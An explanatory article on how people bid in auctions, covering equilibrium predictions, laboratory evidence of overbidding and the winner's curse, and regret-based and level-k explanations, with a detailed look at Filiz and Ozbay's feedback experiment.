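# Regret-averse bidders and level-k reasoning as explanations of how people bid in auctions

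## What does equilibrium theory predict in an auction, and how do people bid instead?

Auction theory studies how people bid for an object when each bidder knows something the others do not. Its standard tool is equilibrium, a set of bidding rules, one per bidder, such that nobody could do better by switching to another rule while the rest keep theirs. Economists have tested equilibrium rules in the laboratory with real money since around 1980, and their subjects have often bid more than the rules prescribe. One explanation is that bidders expect to regret losing at a price they could have paid. Another is that they reason only a step or two about what their rivals will do.

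### Auction formats and kinds of value

The literature returns to four auction formats. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an English auction, the price rises openly and bidders drop out until one remains. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it.

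A bidder in a Dutch auction chooses the price at which to speak up and pays that price if they win, so the decision is the same as choosing a bid in a first-price auction. In an English auction, a bidder with a fixed value for the object chooses when to drop out, and the winner pays the price at which the last rival leaves, as in a second-price auction.

The other distinction is between private and common values. With private values, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and the values are independent of one another, as when people want a painting for their own walls. With a common value, the object is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much, and each bidder has only a private signal of its value. The usual example is an oil lease, where the oil is the same whoever drills but the companies' geologists disagree about how much there is. Most real auctions mix the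 two, and *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) presents the general model that covers the mixtures. Laboratory experiments mostly use the pure cases because their equilibrium is easy to calculate.

### The equilibrium bid with private values

A first-price bidder who bids full value earns nothing by winning. The bid has to come in lower, and every dollar taken off it adds to the profit from winning while reducing the chance of winning at all. Suppose N bidders draw private values from a uniform distribution between 0 and V. Take a bidder with value v who cares only about expected money (a "risk-neutral" bidder) and who expects each rival to bid the fraction (N−1)/N of that rival's own value. A bid of b beats a given rival whenever the rival's value is below bN/(N−1), which has probability bN/((N−1)V). The bid must beat all N−1 rivals, so

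expected profit = (v − b) × [bN / ((N−1)V)]^(N−1).

The constants have no effect on where the maximum lies. Setting the derivative of (v − b)b^(N−1) to zero gives (N−1)(v − b) = b, and therefore

b = (N−1)v/N.

This is the rule the bidder expected the rivals to follow, so if everyone follows it, nobody gains by leaving it. With four bidders and a value of 80, the risk-neutral equilibrium bid is 60. Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, explain that for any distribution of values, the equilibrium bid is the expected highest value among one's rivals, given that it is below one's own value. The highest of three uniform draws between 0 and 80 is 60 on average.

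In a second-price auction, a bidder doesn't need to forecast the rivals' bids. If the bidder's value is again 80, bidding 90 instead of 80 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 80 and 90. If that bid is 85, for example, the bidder who bids 90 wins an object worth 80 and pays 85. Bidding 70 instead of 80 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80. If that bid is 75, the bidder who bids 70 loses the auction and gives up a profit of 5. Bidding one's value is therefore at least as good as any other bid whatever the rivals do, so economists call it a dominant strategy.

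The seller earns the same average revenue in first-price and second-price auctions. With four values between 0 and 100, the highest averages 80, so the first-price auction brings in 60 on average. The second-highest value, which sets the price in the second-price auction, also averages 60. This result, called the revenue equivalence theorem, holds in all four formats when bidders are risk-neutral and have independent private values.

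### Overbidding with private values

In laboratory auctions, the experimenter assigns each subject a value and pays the winner the difference between that value and the price. The experimenter can therefore calculate the equilibrium bid, and overbidding means bidding above it. A subject with a value of 80 who bids 68 against three rivals is overbidding, even though the bid is well below 80.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1985), in *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory; Calibrating Controls for Risk Aversion*, reported that subjects in early first-price experiments bid significantly above (N−1)v/N in groups of four or more, but not in groups of three. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, gave students at the University of Houston values between $0 and $28.30 and showed everyone all the bids and the corresponding values after each round. In first-price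 auctions, 77.9% of bids were above the equilibrium in groups of five and 60.8% in groups of ten. About nine bids in ten were below value, and all ten subjects who bid in both group sizes at once bid more in the larger group, as the theory predicts. The subjects understood the game well enough to shade their bids and respond to competition, but they shaded too little.

*Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1992) describes one series of experiments in which subjects' profits averaged $22.48 per experiment, when risk-neutral bids would have brought them $48.42.

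The economist Glenn Harrison had argued in 1989 that such departures mean little because each one costs so little in expectation. The worked example confirms that the cost is small. If values run from 0 to 100, a bid of 60 by the bidder with value 80 wins with probability 0.512 and earns 10.24 on average, while a bid of 64 wins with probability 0.621 and earns 9.94, which is 0.30 less. But a bid of 56 earns 9.99, only 0.25 less, so the flat payoff does not explain why people err upwards. Cox and colleagues added that tripling the payoffs had not changed bids. They also objected that Harrison had used median bids, which rarely win and so are bound to look harmless.

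In second-price auctions, bidding one's value is the dominant strategy, but 67.2% of the bids that Kagel and Levin collected in groups of five were above value, and only 27% were within five cents of it. The excess was roughly the same at high and low values. Kagel and Levin attributed the overbidding to the illusion that a higher bid improves the chance of winning without much affecting the price. They also argued that experience did little to correct it, since winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. In English auctions, where staying in past one's value and winning means a certain loss, subjects in an earlier experiment settled on the dominant strategy after a few rounds.

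### The winner's curse

With a common value a bidder has to work out what the object is worth as well as how much to shade. Suppose each of N bidders gets a signal drawn uniformly from within a/2 of the true value. Each signal is correct on average. The highest of them is not. N uniform draws divide an interval of length a into N+1 gaps of equal average size, so the highest draw lies on average aN/(N+1) above the bottom of the interval. The true value lies a/2 above the bottom, and the average excess is

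aN/(N+1) − a/2 = a(N−1)/(2(N+1)).

With six bidders and a = 24, this comes to about 8.6. If bids rise with signals, the bidder with the highest signal wins, and that signal exceeds the object's value by 8.6 on average. To break even on average, everyone would have to bid 8.6 below their signal. In equilibrium they bid even lower, about a/2 (here 12) below their signal, except near the ends of the range of possible values. The difference of 3.4 is the winner's expected profit.

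Bidders who face more rivals must shade their bids more to avoid losing money. An equilibrium bidder shades by a/2. According to Kagel and Levin's (2001) survey of the experiments, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a bidder in a group of four must shade by 60% of that amount to break even, and a bidder in a group of seven by 75%.

The idea came from three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell. In 1971 they claimed that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases year after year because the winners had ignored that winning meant their estimates were probably too high. Many economists doubted this, and field data could not settle the question because outsiders seldom know what each company believed when it bid, so researchers turned to experiments. In 1983 Bazerman and Samuelson asked MBA students to bid on jars of coins and paper clips, with each jar worth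 $8.00. The students' average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. A few extreme bids accounted for much of that result, and the students had no chance to learn between auctions.

Later experiments that Kagel and Levin survey ruled out both excuses. The experimenters drew the true value and the signals from known distributions, announced all bids, signals and the true value after every round, and declared subjects bankrupt when their cash ran out. In the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 59% of all bids and 82% of winning bids exceeded the object's expected value to the bidder with the highest signal. About 40% of the subjects went bankrupt.

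Experience helped somewhat. Subjects who had been in at least one earlier experiment earned $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost $0.54, compared with an equilibrium gain of $4.82. They bid higher when they faced more rivals, but they should have bid lower. A second test also contradicted the equilibrium prediction. Announcing the lowest signal should have raised the seller's revenue, by $1.78 in the larger groups, but it cut revenue by $1.79, presumably because the most optimistic bidders lowered their estimates.

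Subjects in these experiments could not lose more than their cash balance, so gambling may have been rational for them. Lind and Plott therefore ran common-value auctions alongside private-value auctions that gave subjects a steady income, and had subjects agree to work off any remaining debt by photocopying and running errands. The losses largely persisted.

Researchers use "winner's curse" in two senses. Some reserve it for bids above the expected value given that one wins. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, apply the term to any overbidding in a common-value auction, so by their definition even the profitable groups of three and four suffered from it. The wider sense makes it easier to ask whether overbidding has the same cause in both kinds of auction.

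### The earlier explanations

For private values, the oldest explanation is risk aversion. A risk-averse person bids higher, giving up some profit for a better chance of getting any. In Cox and colleagues' preferred version, the utility of winning is (v − b)^r, where r = 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and a smaller r means more risk aversion. The earlier calculation then gives b = (N−1)v/(N−1+r), and r = 0.5 raises the bid from 60 to 68.6. Cox and colleagues let r differ from person to person because, in 13 of 23 groups, they could reject the hypothesis that all members used the same bidding rule. The model also implies that tripling all payoffs should not change bids, which is what they saw. *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1988) reported results from 47 experiments that generally supported a model of this family.

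Direct attempts to manipulate risk attitudes, however, had little success. Cox and colleagues paid winners in lottery tickets, which should make anyone who maximises expected utility bid as if risk-neutral. Of ten subjects who had been overbidding for cash, only one lowered their bids to the risk-neutral level. Cox and colleagues blamed the lottery method. Risk aversion also cannot explain why people bid anything other than their value in second-price auctions, where bidding one's value is dominant whatever one's attitude to risk. Kagel and Levin tested the explanation further with a third-price auction, a format they invented for the purpose, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. Equilibrium bids in this format are above value, and risk aversion should lower them. In groups of five, most bids were below the risk-neutral equilibrium, but in groups of ten, about 60% were above it.

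People may bid more because they enjoy winning. In a joy-of-winning model, winning adds a fixed amount w to the winner's profit, so a bidder behaves as though the object were worth v + w. If everyone shares the same w, equilibrium bids rise by exactly w in both first-price and second-price auctions. This would explain the fixed markup in second-price auctions, but the markup should then also persist in English auctions, and it did not. Cox and colleagues had people bid against computer-simulated rivals and either paid them a real bonus for winning or charged them a fee. Bids moved as the model predicts in 35 of 45 cases. This is good evidence that people respond to a bonus, but it doesn't show that they value winning itself when no bonus is paid.

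In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), bidders choose with some noise, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and take account of the noise in everybody else's choices. Palfrey, Goeree and Holt (2000), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-value Auctions*, ran two versions of a private-value auction that differed in how much overbidding cost relative to underbidding. Subjects overbid in both, and more often in the version where overbidding cost relatively less. Noise alone did not fully explain the bids, but a model that combined it with risk aversion tracked them closely. Replacing risk aversion with joy of winning made the fit significantly worse.

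Cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin proposed, addresses common values. Its bidders predict the distribution of others' bids correctly but underrate how far those bids depend on others' signals. In place of the correct expected value they use a mixture,

(1 − χ) × (expected value given one's signal and winning) + χ × (expected value given one's signal alone),

where χ runs from 0, the ordinary equilibrium, to 1, complete neglect. Take the six bidders with a = 24 and a signal of 100. The first term is 91.4, the second is 100, and a half-cursed bidder reckons with 95.7. Intermediate values of χ suit the evidence rather well, since subjects lose money and yet, as Lind and Plott noticed, bid closer to equilibrium than to total naivety. But with private values there is nothing to infer from winning. The two terms coincide and, as Crawford and Iriberri point out, the theory then leaves private-value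 overbidding unexplained.

### What bidders want and what they believe

Anticipated regret, like risk aversion and joy of winning, changes what a bidder wants. Bidders in Filiz and Ozbay's model forecast their rivals' bids correctly, but they suffer if they lose and learn that they would have been willing to pay the winning price, or if they win and learn that they paid more than they needed to. In the formula for expected profit in a first-price auction, this regret changes the payoffs from winning and losing. A level-k bidder wants only money but assumes that rivals reason more simply than they do, which changes the probability of winning in the formula. In a common-value auction, this mistake also distorts what the bidder infers from having won.

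Bids alone may not reveal whether bidders' wants or their beliefs have changed. If G(b) is the probability that a bid of b wins, a risk-averse bidder who maximises (v − b)^r × G(b) chooses the same bid as a risk-neutral one who maximises (v − b) × G(b)^(1/r), because the second expression is the first raised to the power 1/r. The second bidder has ordinary wants but underestimates the chance of winning. Cox and colleagues conceded in 1985 that every experiment run up to then fitted both descriptions equally well, and that they had chosen risk aversion because it belonged to standard theory. To separate wants from beliefs, an experimenter has to vary something that should affect only one of them, such as what bidders will find out after the auction.

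## How does expecting to feel regret change the best bid?

In ordinary decision theory, only the outcome of the chosen option counts, so what people find out afterward makes no difference. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, proposed instead that people compare what they got with what another option would have brought them, and that they foresee this comparison when they choose. Some people may pay a premium to avoid this comparison, according to *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, a sequel to Bell's article.

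Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, give a general form of the theory:

utility = V(outcome) − f(V(best available outcome) − V(outcome)).

Here V is the value of an outcome taken by itself, and f turns the shortfall into regret. Suppose someone can take $1 or a gamble that pays $2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and will see how the gamble came out either way. Let V be money, and let each dollar of shortfall cost θ. A person who takes the $1 misses out on another dollar with probability 0.6, so the safe option is worth 1 − 0.6θ. The gamble is worth 1.2 − 0.4θ, which is more for every θ. It is also the option with more expected money, and this is no accident. When regret is proportional to the shortfall,

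utility = (1 + θ) × outcome − θ × best available outcome,

and the last term is the same whatever the person chooses. Proportional regret therefore hurts without changing any decision, as long as people learn how every option would have turned out. For this reason the early regret theorists worked mostly with curved versions of f. In auctions, proportional regret is enough to change behaviour, because bidders often learn only part of what happened and may mind one kind of mistake more than another.

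### Money left on the table

Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at v, and the highest rival bid is z, which is below v. In hindsight, the bidder could have earned almost v − z by bidding just above z. A bidder who won with a bid of b earned v − b, which falls short by b − z. This shortfall is called winner regret, or "money left on the table". A bidder who lost earned nothing, and the shortfall of v − z is called loser regret.

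*The Effect of Regret on Optimal Bidding in Auctions* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, working paper 1987, journal article 1989) introduced both regrets into auction theory and gave them equal weight. Its main theorem is that if losers learn the winning price, the best bid does not depend on how much bidders care about regret compared with profit. As with the gamble, this is because the best profit available in hindsight does not depend on one's own bid.

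Engelbrecht-Wiggans suspected that in practice winners' regret might outweigh losers' regret, in which case bids should be lower than without regret. Regret therefore entered auction theory as a reason to bid less, if it made any difference. It can explain overbidding only if losers' regret is stronger than winners' regret.

### Two utility functions and two equilibrium conditions

Filiz and Ozbay separated the two regrets and tied each to a piece of information. In their first case, the winner learns the second-highest bid, b₂, and losers learn nothing more than that they lost. A bidder's utility is

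v − b − h(b − b₂) after winning, and 0 after losing.

In their second case, losers learn the winning bid, b_w, and the winner learns nothing more. Utility is then

v − b after winning, and −g(v − b_w) after losing.

The functions h and g are never negative and never fall as the shortfall grows. A winner who only just beat the runner-up has nothing to regret, so h(0) = 0. A loser regrets nothing if the winning bid was at or above their own value, so g is zero in that case.

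Filiz and Ozbay then looked for a bidding rule b(v) that is best for each bidder when everyone else uses it. Let X be the highest value among a bidder's rivals. Without regret, the equilibrium bid is E[X | X < v], the average of X when it is below v. With winner regret, the rule must satisfy

b(v) + E[h(b(v) − b(X)) | X < v] = E[X | X < v].

The left side is the winner's payment plus the regret the winner expects to feel. In equilibrium, this sum equals what a winner without regret would pay, so the bid falls by exactly the amount of expected regret.

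With loser regret, the condition is

b(v) = E[X | X < v] + E[g(X − b(X)) | X < v].

The regret in this formula belongs to bidders with values lower than v. Loser regret affects the choice of bid only through near misses. A bidder who loses by a wide margin would still have lost with a slightly higher bid and felt the same regret, which depends on the winning bid. But a bidder who loses by a cent could have gained v − b and avoided a regret of g(v − b) by bidding slightly more. The possibility of a near miss therefore leads every bidder to bid more, and a bidder with value v has to stay ahead of all the bidders with lower values, who are bidding more for the same reason. The last term is the sum of these effects over the lower values.

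Winner regret can only lower the equilibrium bid, and loser regret can only raise it, for any distribution of values and for both straight and curved regret functions. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2006) showed in *Regret in auctions* that the effects have the same directions in a more general setting, where values may depend on what other bidders know. In that setting, a bidder who was bidding below value and becomes more sensitive to near misses does better by bidding more.

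### The linear case

To get numbers, let winner regret be β times the money left on the table and loser regret α times the profit missed. Take a bidder with value v against N − 1 rivals who draw their values uniformly between 0 and V and bid a fraction k of them. The highest rival bid is below z with probability

G(z) = [z/(kV)]^(N−1).

A bid of b then has expected utility

(v − b)G(b) − β × (average of b − z over rival bids below b) − α × (average of v − z over rival bids between b and v),

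where each average counts the remaining cases as zero. Now raise the bid by a small amount. In the cases where the bidder was winning anyway, which have probability G(b), the price rises and so does the money left on the table. The cost per dollar is (1 + β)G(b). In the cases where the bidder was just losing, the raise brings in a profit of v − b and removes a regret of α(v − b). The gain per dollar is (1 + α)(v − b)G′(b), where G′ is the derivative of G. At the best bid the two are equal:

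(1 + α)(v − b)G′(b) = (1 + β)G(b).

For this G, the ratio G′(b)/G(b) is (N − 1)/b. Substituting it and solving for b gives

b = (N−1)(1+α)v / ((N−1)(1+α) + 1 + β).

The fraction k no longer appears in the formula, so the bidder doesn't need to know how far the rivals shade their bids, as long as the bid the formula gives is within the range of bids they might make. If everyone follows the formula, nobody gains by deviating from it.

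Dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 + β shows that the formula depends on α and β only through the ratio (1+α)/(1+β). When α and β are equal, the ratio is 1 and the formula goes back to (N−1)v/N, however strong the regrets are, as in Engelbrecht-Wiggans's theorem.

With four bidders and a value of 80, the equilibrium bid without regret is 60. If a dollar of missed profit hurts as much as a dollar of profit pleases (α = 1) and there is no winner regret, the bid rises to 6/7 of 80, or about 68.6. With β = 1 and no loser regret, it falls to 3/5 of 80, or 48. With α = 1 and β = 1, it is 60 again. These numbers also satisfy the equilibrium conditions. In the case with only winner regret, the strongest rival that a winner with value 80 beats has an average value of 60 and bids 36 on average. The winner therefore pays an average of 12 more than was needed to win, and adding this to the bid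 of 48 gives 60, the bid without regret.

Regret changes the bid less when there are more bidders. For a bidder with value 80, loser regret alone (α = 1) raises the equilibrium bid by 13.3 against one rival, 8.6 against three and 3.8 against nine, because competition already brings the bid close to value. Loser regret never raises the bid above value, however strong it is, because losing to a bid above one's value causes no regret.

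Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok also allow a fixed amount of regret, which a loser feels whenever the winning bid was below the object's value to the loser, no matter how far below. If this regret is worth 5 and nothing else changes the bid, our bidder bids as if the object were worth 85, and the bid rises from 60 to 63.75. They can also include a fixed pleasure in winning, so their model contains a joy of winning as a special case. That makes the model more flexible but also harder to refute. Even the simple formula, without these fixed terms, is identical to the formula for a risk-averse bidder with r = (1+β)/(1+α).

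### What regret does in the other auction formats

In a second-price auction, the winner could not have won at a lower price with a different bid, so there is no winner regret.

Filiz and Ozbay prove that bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy when losers can feel regret. A loser could feel regret after bidding less than the object was worth and seeing it sell for a price between their bid and its value. Someone who bids their value never misses a chance to buy the object for less than it is worth to them, while someone who loses by bidding less suffers regret as well as the missed profit. Loser regret is therefore an extra reason not to bid too little, but it gives nobody a reason to bid more than the object is worth.

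The same holds in an English auction. The price stops rising as soon as the last rival leaves, and a bidder who stays until the price reaches their value cannot lose the item at a price below that value.

These predictions fit English auctions well, where subjects learn to drop out at their values, but fit second-price auctions poorly, where most subjects bid above value when the rules let them. Filiz and Ozbay acknowledge that their theory fits an early experiment by Coppinger, Smith and Titus, in which subjects could not bid above value, but not a later one by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, in which they could. At best, anticipated regret explains overbidding only in auctions where winners pay their own bids.

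A Dutch auction is such a format. Everyone sees the price at which the winner stops the clock, so losers know whether they would have been willing to pay it. The winner never learns how much longer it would have been safe to wait. According to Filiz and Ozbay, loser regret therefore works as it does in a first-price auction with an announced winning bid, and winner regret does not arise. Regret thus breaks the equivalence between Dutch and first-price auctions, which in standard theory holds whatever bidders learn afterwards.

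Revenue equivalence among the four formats also no longer holds. The highest of four values between 0 and 100 averages 80, and the linear formula makes bids proportional to values. The bids worked out above for a value of 80 are therefore also the seller's average revenue.

| Format | No regret | Loser regret only (α = 1) | Winner regret only (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, with the relevant bid revealed | 60 | 68.6 | 48 |
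| Dutch | 60 | 68.6 | 60 |
| Second-price | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| English | 60 | 60 | 60 |

What the seller reveals is therefore part of the auction's design. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok returned to this in *Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, which gives the US government's policy of revealing losing bids as an example. Winners need to see a losing bid to regret having paid too much.

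The prediction for Dutch auctions has had mixed support. In early experiments, subjects bid less in Dutch auctions than in first-price ones, which neither the standard theory nor loser regret predicts. Kwasnica and Katok later found that Dutch bids rose to the first-price level when the clock ran more slowly. Filiz and Ozbay suggest that a slow clock gives bidders time to imagine losing at an affordable price. That may be right, but their model doesn't include clock speed, and people could respond to a slower clock for other reasons.

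Bidders in a third-price auction can feel another kind of regret. Equilibrium bids are above value, so the winner may pay more than the object is worth and wish to have lost. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok show that this regret lowers bids, while loser regret still raises them. In a simulation of equilibrium bidding, they found that the expected loss from paying more than the object is worth was more than twice as large with five bidders as with ten. This would explain why subjects in Kagel and Levin's third-price auctions mostly bid below the equilibrium in groups of five and above it in groups of ten. However, the explanation came after the data, and because the two regrets move bids in opposite directions with unknown strength, the theory could have fit other patterns too.

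### Do people regret only what they will learn?

The table depends on a premise that Filiz and Ozbay take from Bell. To feel regret about an option, a person must learn how it would have turned out. To anticipate that regret, they must know beforehand that they will learn this. Without the premise, it would not matter which bids the seller reveals, and winners of Dutch auctions could also regret bidding too early.

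Some evidence from outside auctions suggests that people act to avoid regret they expect to feel. *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023) describes the Dutch postcode lottery, where the ticket number is the player's own postcode. When a postcode wins, residents who didn't buy a ticket learn from their neighbours and from television that they would have won. Lotteries of this kind appear to motivate people more than ordinary ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Zeelenberg and Beattie with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers who expected to learn the smallest offer the other would have accepted made lower offers. A generous offer can give away more than was needed, so these proposers seem to have anticipated something very like winner regret.

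Such findings show that feedback strengthens regret, but not that regret disappears without it. Losing bidders can often infer what they missed. Suppose the bidder from the earlier example, who has value 80 and bids 60, faces three rivals who bid three quarters of their values. None of the rivals can bid more than 75, so if our bidder loses, they know without being told that the winning bid was below their value, and they can work out that they missed a profit of about 12 on average. In Filiz and Ozbay's experiment, subjects who were to learn only whether they had won still expected some regret. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very much"), they rated it 3.89 if they lost and 1.39 if they won. Subjects who would be told the winning bid rated their regret at losing 6.19. Filiz and Ozbay accept that bidders may feel loser regret "in expectation". This is sensible, but it weakens their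 premise for ruling out winner regret in Dutch auctions.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok assume that a bidder who can only infer rivals' bids averages regret over all the bids they might have made. If the regret weights α and β are fixed, average regret is the same whether or not anyone reveals the bids, so feedback has no effect. Feedback can matter only if it changes the weights, and they suggest that it does so by making one kind of regret more vivid. They point out that an experiment that varies feedback therefore tests two hypotheses at once, one about regret and one about vividness. If bids don't change, either hypothesis could be wrong.

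Engelbrecht-Wiggans's original paper instead assumed that a loser who doesn't learn the price compares their value with the average winning price. Suppose that a bidder with value 30 bids 22.5 against the same three rivals and loses. The winning bid in such cases averages about 57, so the bidder assumes that they could not have won at a profit and feels no regret. But the winning bid is below 30 in about 4% of these cases, and a bidder who knew the price would regret losing each of them. Hiding the price from losers removes this regret, and in an example with two bidders and equal weights on profit and regret, Engelbrecht-Wiggans shows that doing so lowers the equilibrium bid at every value. Bidders with low values bid a third of their value instead of half.

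Battigalli and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory. In their model, players look back at the end of a game, consider what they now know, and ask which other choice would have earned the most on average:

utility = money earned − θ × (most that any choice would have earned on average, given what the player knows at the end − money earned).

This is the linear version, with a single weight θ for both winner and loser regret. In the gamble from the beginning of this section, suppose that people who take the $1 never see the gamble's result. They know only that it was worth $1.20 on average, so they regret 0.20 instead of an average of 0.60. The safe option is now worth 1 − 0.2θ, which beats the gamble's 1.2 − 0.4θ once θ is above 1. The person's tastes are the same as before, but taking the safe option now spares them from learning that the gamble would have paid more.

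In a first-price auction, hiding the losing bids spares the winner regret. Suppose our bidder with value 80 has won with a bid of 60. If they learn the second-highest bid, which averages 45, they regret overpaying by 15 on average. If they learn only that they won, they know that every rival bid less than 60, but not how much less. A bid of 50 would have earned 30 instead of 20, but it would have beaten those bids only 58% of the time, for an average of 17.4. No other bid looks better than 60, so they have nothing to regret. Losers still see the winning bid and feel their regret in full, so expecting regret leads bidders to bid more.

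Battigalli and colleagues prove for two bidders that hiding the losing bids never lowers the best reply to a given pattern of rival bids, and they add that hiding the winning bid has the opposite effect. When only the winning bid is public, a bidder learns more by bidding low, because a low bidder loses more often and then sees exactly what the rival bid. With better information, the bidder can see more clearly what they should have bid and feels more regret, so low bids become less attractive. When everyone sees all the bids, a bidder learns the same things whatever they bid, and regret cancels out of the comparison between bids, as in the earlier theorem. Battigalli and colleagues object that earlier researchers had just assumed that winners feel no regret when the losing bids are hidden. In their own theory, the effect of feedback follows from a utility function that stays the same whichever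 bids are revealed.

The table compares the three treatments for a bidder with value 80 and three rivals who bid three quarters of their values. The regret weights α, β and θ all equal 1.

| What bidders learn | Regret only over revealed bids (Filiz and Ozbay) | Average over possible bids, fixed weights (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok) | Best alternative given what one knows (Battigalli and colleagues) |
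|---|---|---|---|
| All bids | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Losers learn the winning bid | 68.6 | 60 | 65.5 |
| The winner learns the second-highest bid | 48 | 60 | 54.8 |
| Only whether they won | 60 | 60 | 63.0 |

The last column changes less than the first because bidders can still draw inferences when bids are hidden. In the second row, for instance, a winner who has bid well above 60 can tell that a lower bid would have been better on average, and expecting this regret keeps the bid down.

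Vravosinos raises another doubt about applying regret from solitary choices to games, where players can blame each other. In that model, blame reduces a player's regret when the other player passed up a best response that would have left both better off. Blame should do little to reduce regret in first-price auctions. The winner's best response to a losing bid is to bid just above it, which still leaves the loser with nothing. A losing rival could not have lowered the winner's price, because winners pay their own bids.

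The weights in the table are illustrative, and nobody can observe them directly. If bids rose when losers learned the winning bid, that would fit the first and last columns equally well, and it would also fit the middle column if feedback changed the weights. The bottom row separates the treatments better, because bidders who learn only whether they won should bid 60 if regret requires feedback and somewhat more if inference is enough. But risk aversion, or any other cause of overbidding, would also raise their bids.

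## Do people bid more when they know they will learn the winning bid?

Subjects in Cox, Smith and Walker's 1988 experiments overbid, and after each auction they learned the winning bid but no other bids. If people dread finding out that they could have afforded the winning price, announcing it may have caused some of the overbidding. In a 2007 article in the *American Economic Review*, Filiz and Ozbay tested this idea by changing only what bidders would learn after the auction.

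### A single auction with ten possible values

Most auction experiments repeat the auction many times, but Filiz and Ozbay held only one. In a repeated auction, a subject who has just lost to a bid they could have afforded to beat may bid more in the next round because they are still annoyed or have learned something about their rivals. Neither reason requires them to foresee regret. In a single auction, feedback can affect bids only through what people expect to learn.

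A single auction yields only one bid per person, which is too little to show how bids depend on value. Each subject, an undergraduate at New York University, therefore received a list of ten possible values between 0 and 100 experimental dollars and wrote a bid next to each, knowing that only one would count. When everyone had finished, a subject drew a card numbered from 1 to 10 to pick the line that applied to everybody. In each group of four, the highest bidder on that line won and received the difference between value and bid, converted at two experimental dollars to one US dollar. Equilibrium bidding would have earned each person $2.50 on average.

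The values came from a uniform distribution, so the risk-neutral equilibrium bid was 0.75 of value. Filiz and Ozbay note that this distribution also controls for level-k reasoning, which here leads to the same bid.

The instructions differed on one page, where 28 subjects read that they would learn only whether they had won. Another 32 read that the winner would also learn the second-highest bid, and 36 read that losers would also learn the highest bid. After bidding but before anyone drew the card, the subjects rated how strongly they expected to feel each of eight emotions if they lost or if they won.

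### Higher bids with loser feedback

Filiz and Ozbay averaged the bids made at each value and fitted a straight line through zero, whose slope is the share of value that people bid. The slope was 0.79 without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.775 to 0.805), 0.77 with winner feedback (0.748 to 0.796) and 0.87 with loser feedback (0.852 to 0.893). For an object worth 80, these slopes mean bids of about 63, 62 and 70. With winner feedback, 31% of subjects bid less than 0.7 of their value on average, compared with 5% with loser feedback.

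The increase from 0.79 to 0.87 is large. Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, point out that if bidders followed the equilibrium strategy, a seller would need six of them instead of four to get a similar increase, whereas announcing the winning bid costs nothing.

With four bidders and no winner regret, the linear regret formula gives a slope of (3 + 3α)/(4 + 3α). Setting this equal to 0.87 gives α = 1.23, so missing a dollar of profit would hurt a bidder a little more than earning a dollar would please them. The estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for the slope gives a range for α of about 0.9 to 1.8. It also attributes all the overbidding in the loser condition to regret, although subjects without feedback overbid too, with a slope of 0.79 that gives α = 0.25.

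Subjects who expected to learn the winning bid rated the regret they would feel at losing 6.19 out of 9, while those who expected to learn the second-highest bid rated the regret they would feel at winning only 2.69. Filiz and Ozbay conclude that people anticipate loser regret but not winner regret. But this compares people who imagined losing with people who imagined winning, and subjects expected more regret from losing even without feedback. Compared with the ratings without feedback, expecting to learn the winning bid added 2.30 points to the regret at losing, and expecting to learn the second-highest bid added 1.30 to the regret at winning. The second increase is statistically significant, so subjects did anticipate some winner regret, but they did not bid significantly less.

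Loser feedback also raised regret more than any other emotion. Envy, which could be another reason to outbid a rival, rose only from 4.00 to 4.61.

Within the loser condition, people who expected more regret tended to bid more. The correlation between a subject's regret rating and their average ratio of bid to value was 0.26, which is not significant in a two-sided test with 36 people. It rose to 0.33 when Filiz and Ozbay replaced the rating with a yes-or-no measure of above-average regret, and to 0.43 when they also classified the bids as above or below the slope of 0.87. They report a t-statistic of 9.08 for the last correlation, but with 36 people it should be about 2.8, which is still significant. The correlation between the rating and each person's own α was 0.33. All four correlations come from the same data, so together they are one modest piece of evidence.

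### Weak points in the New York experiment

The survey came after the bidding, so people who had bid high could have reported a strong fear of regret to justify their bids. Asking first would have been worse, because it would have made everyone think about regret before they bid.

All the groups used the same four lists of values, so differences in values cannot explain differences in bids between conditions, but the slopes come from only 40 values. Each of the six sessions also had only one feedback condition, so anything peculiar to a session could look like an effect of feedback.

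A more serious problem is the small number of people. Someone who bids high at one value usually bids high at the other nine, so ten bids from one person carry much less information than ten bids from different people. Fitting a line to averages hides this. In a later survey, Kagel and Levin called the statistical significance of the results "suspect". When Katuščák and colleagues reanalysed the individual bids and allowed for the similarity among each person's bids, the standard error of the slope without feedback rose from 0.007 to 0.029. The difference between loser feedback and no feedback, 0.093 in this analysis, remained significant (p = 0.003). But the slope without feedback was no longer significantly above 0.75, so there may have been no overbidding in that condition for inferred regret to explain.

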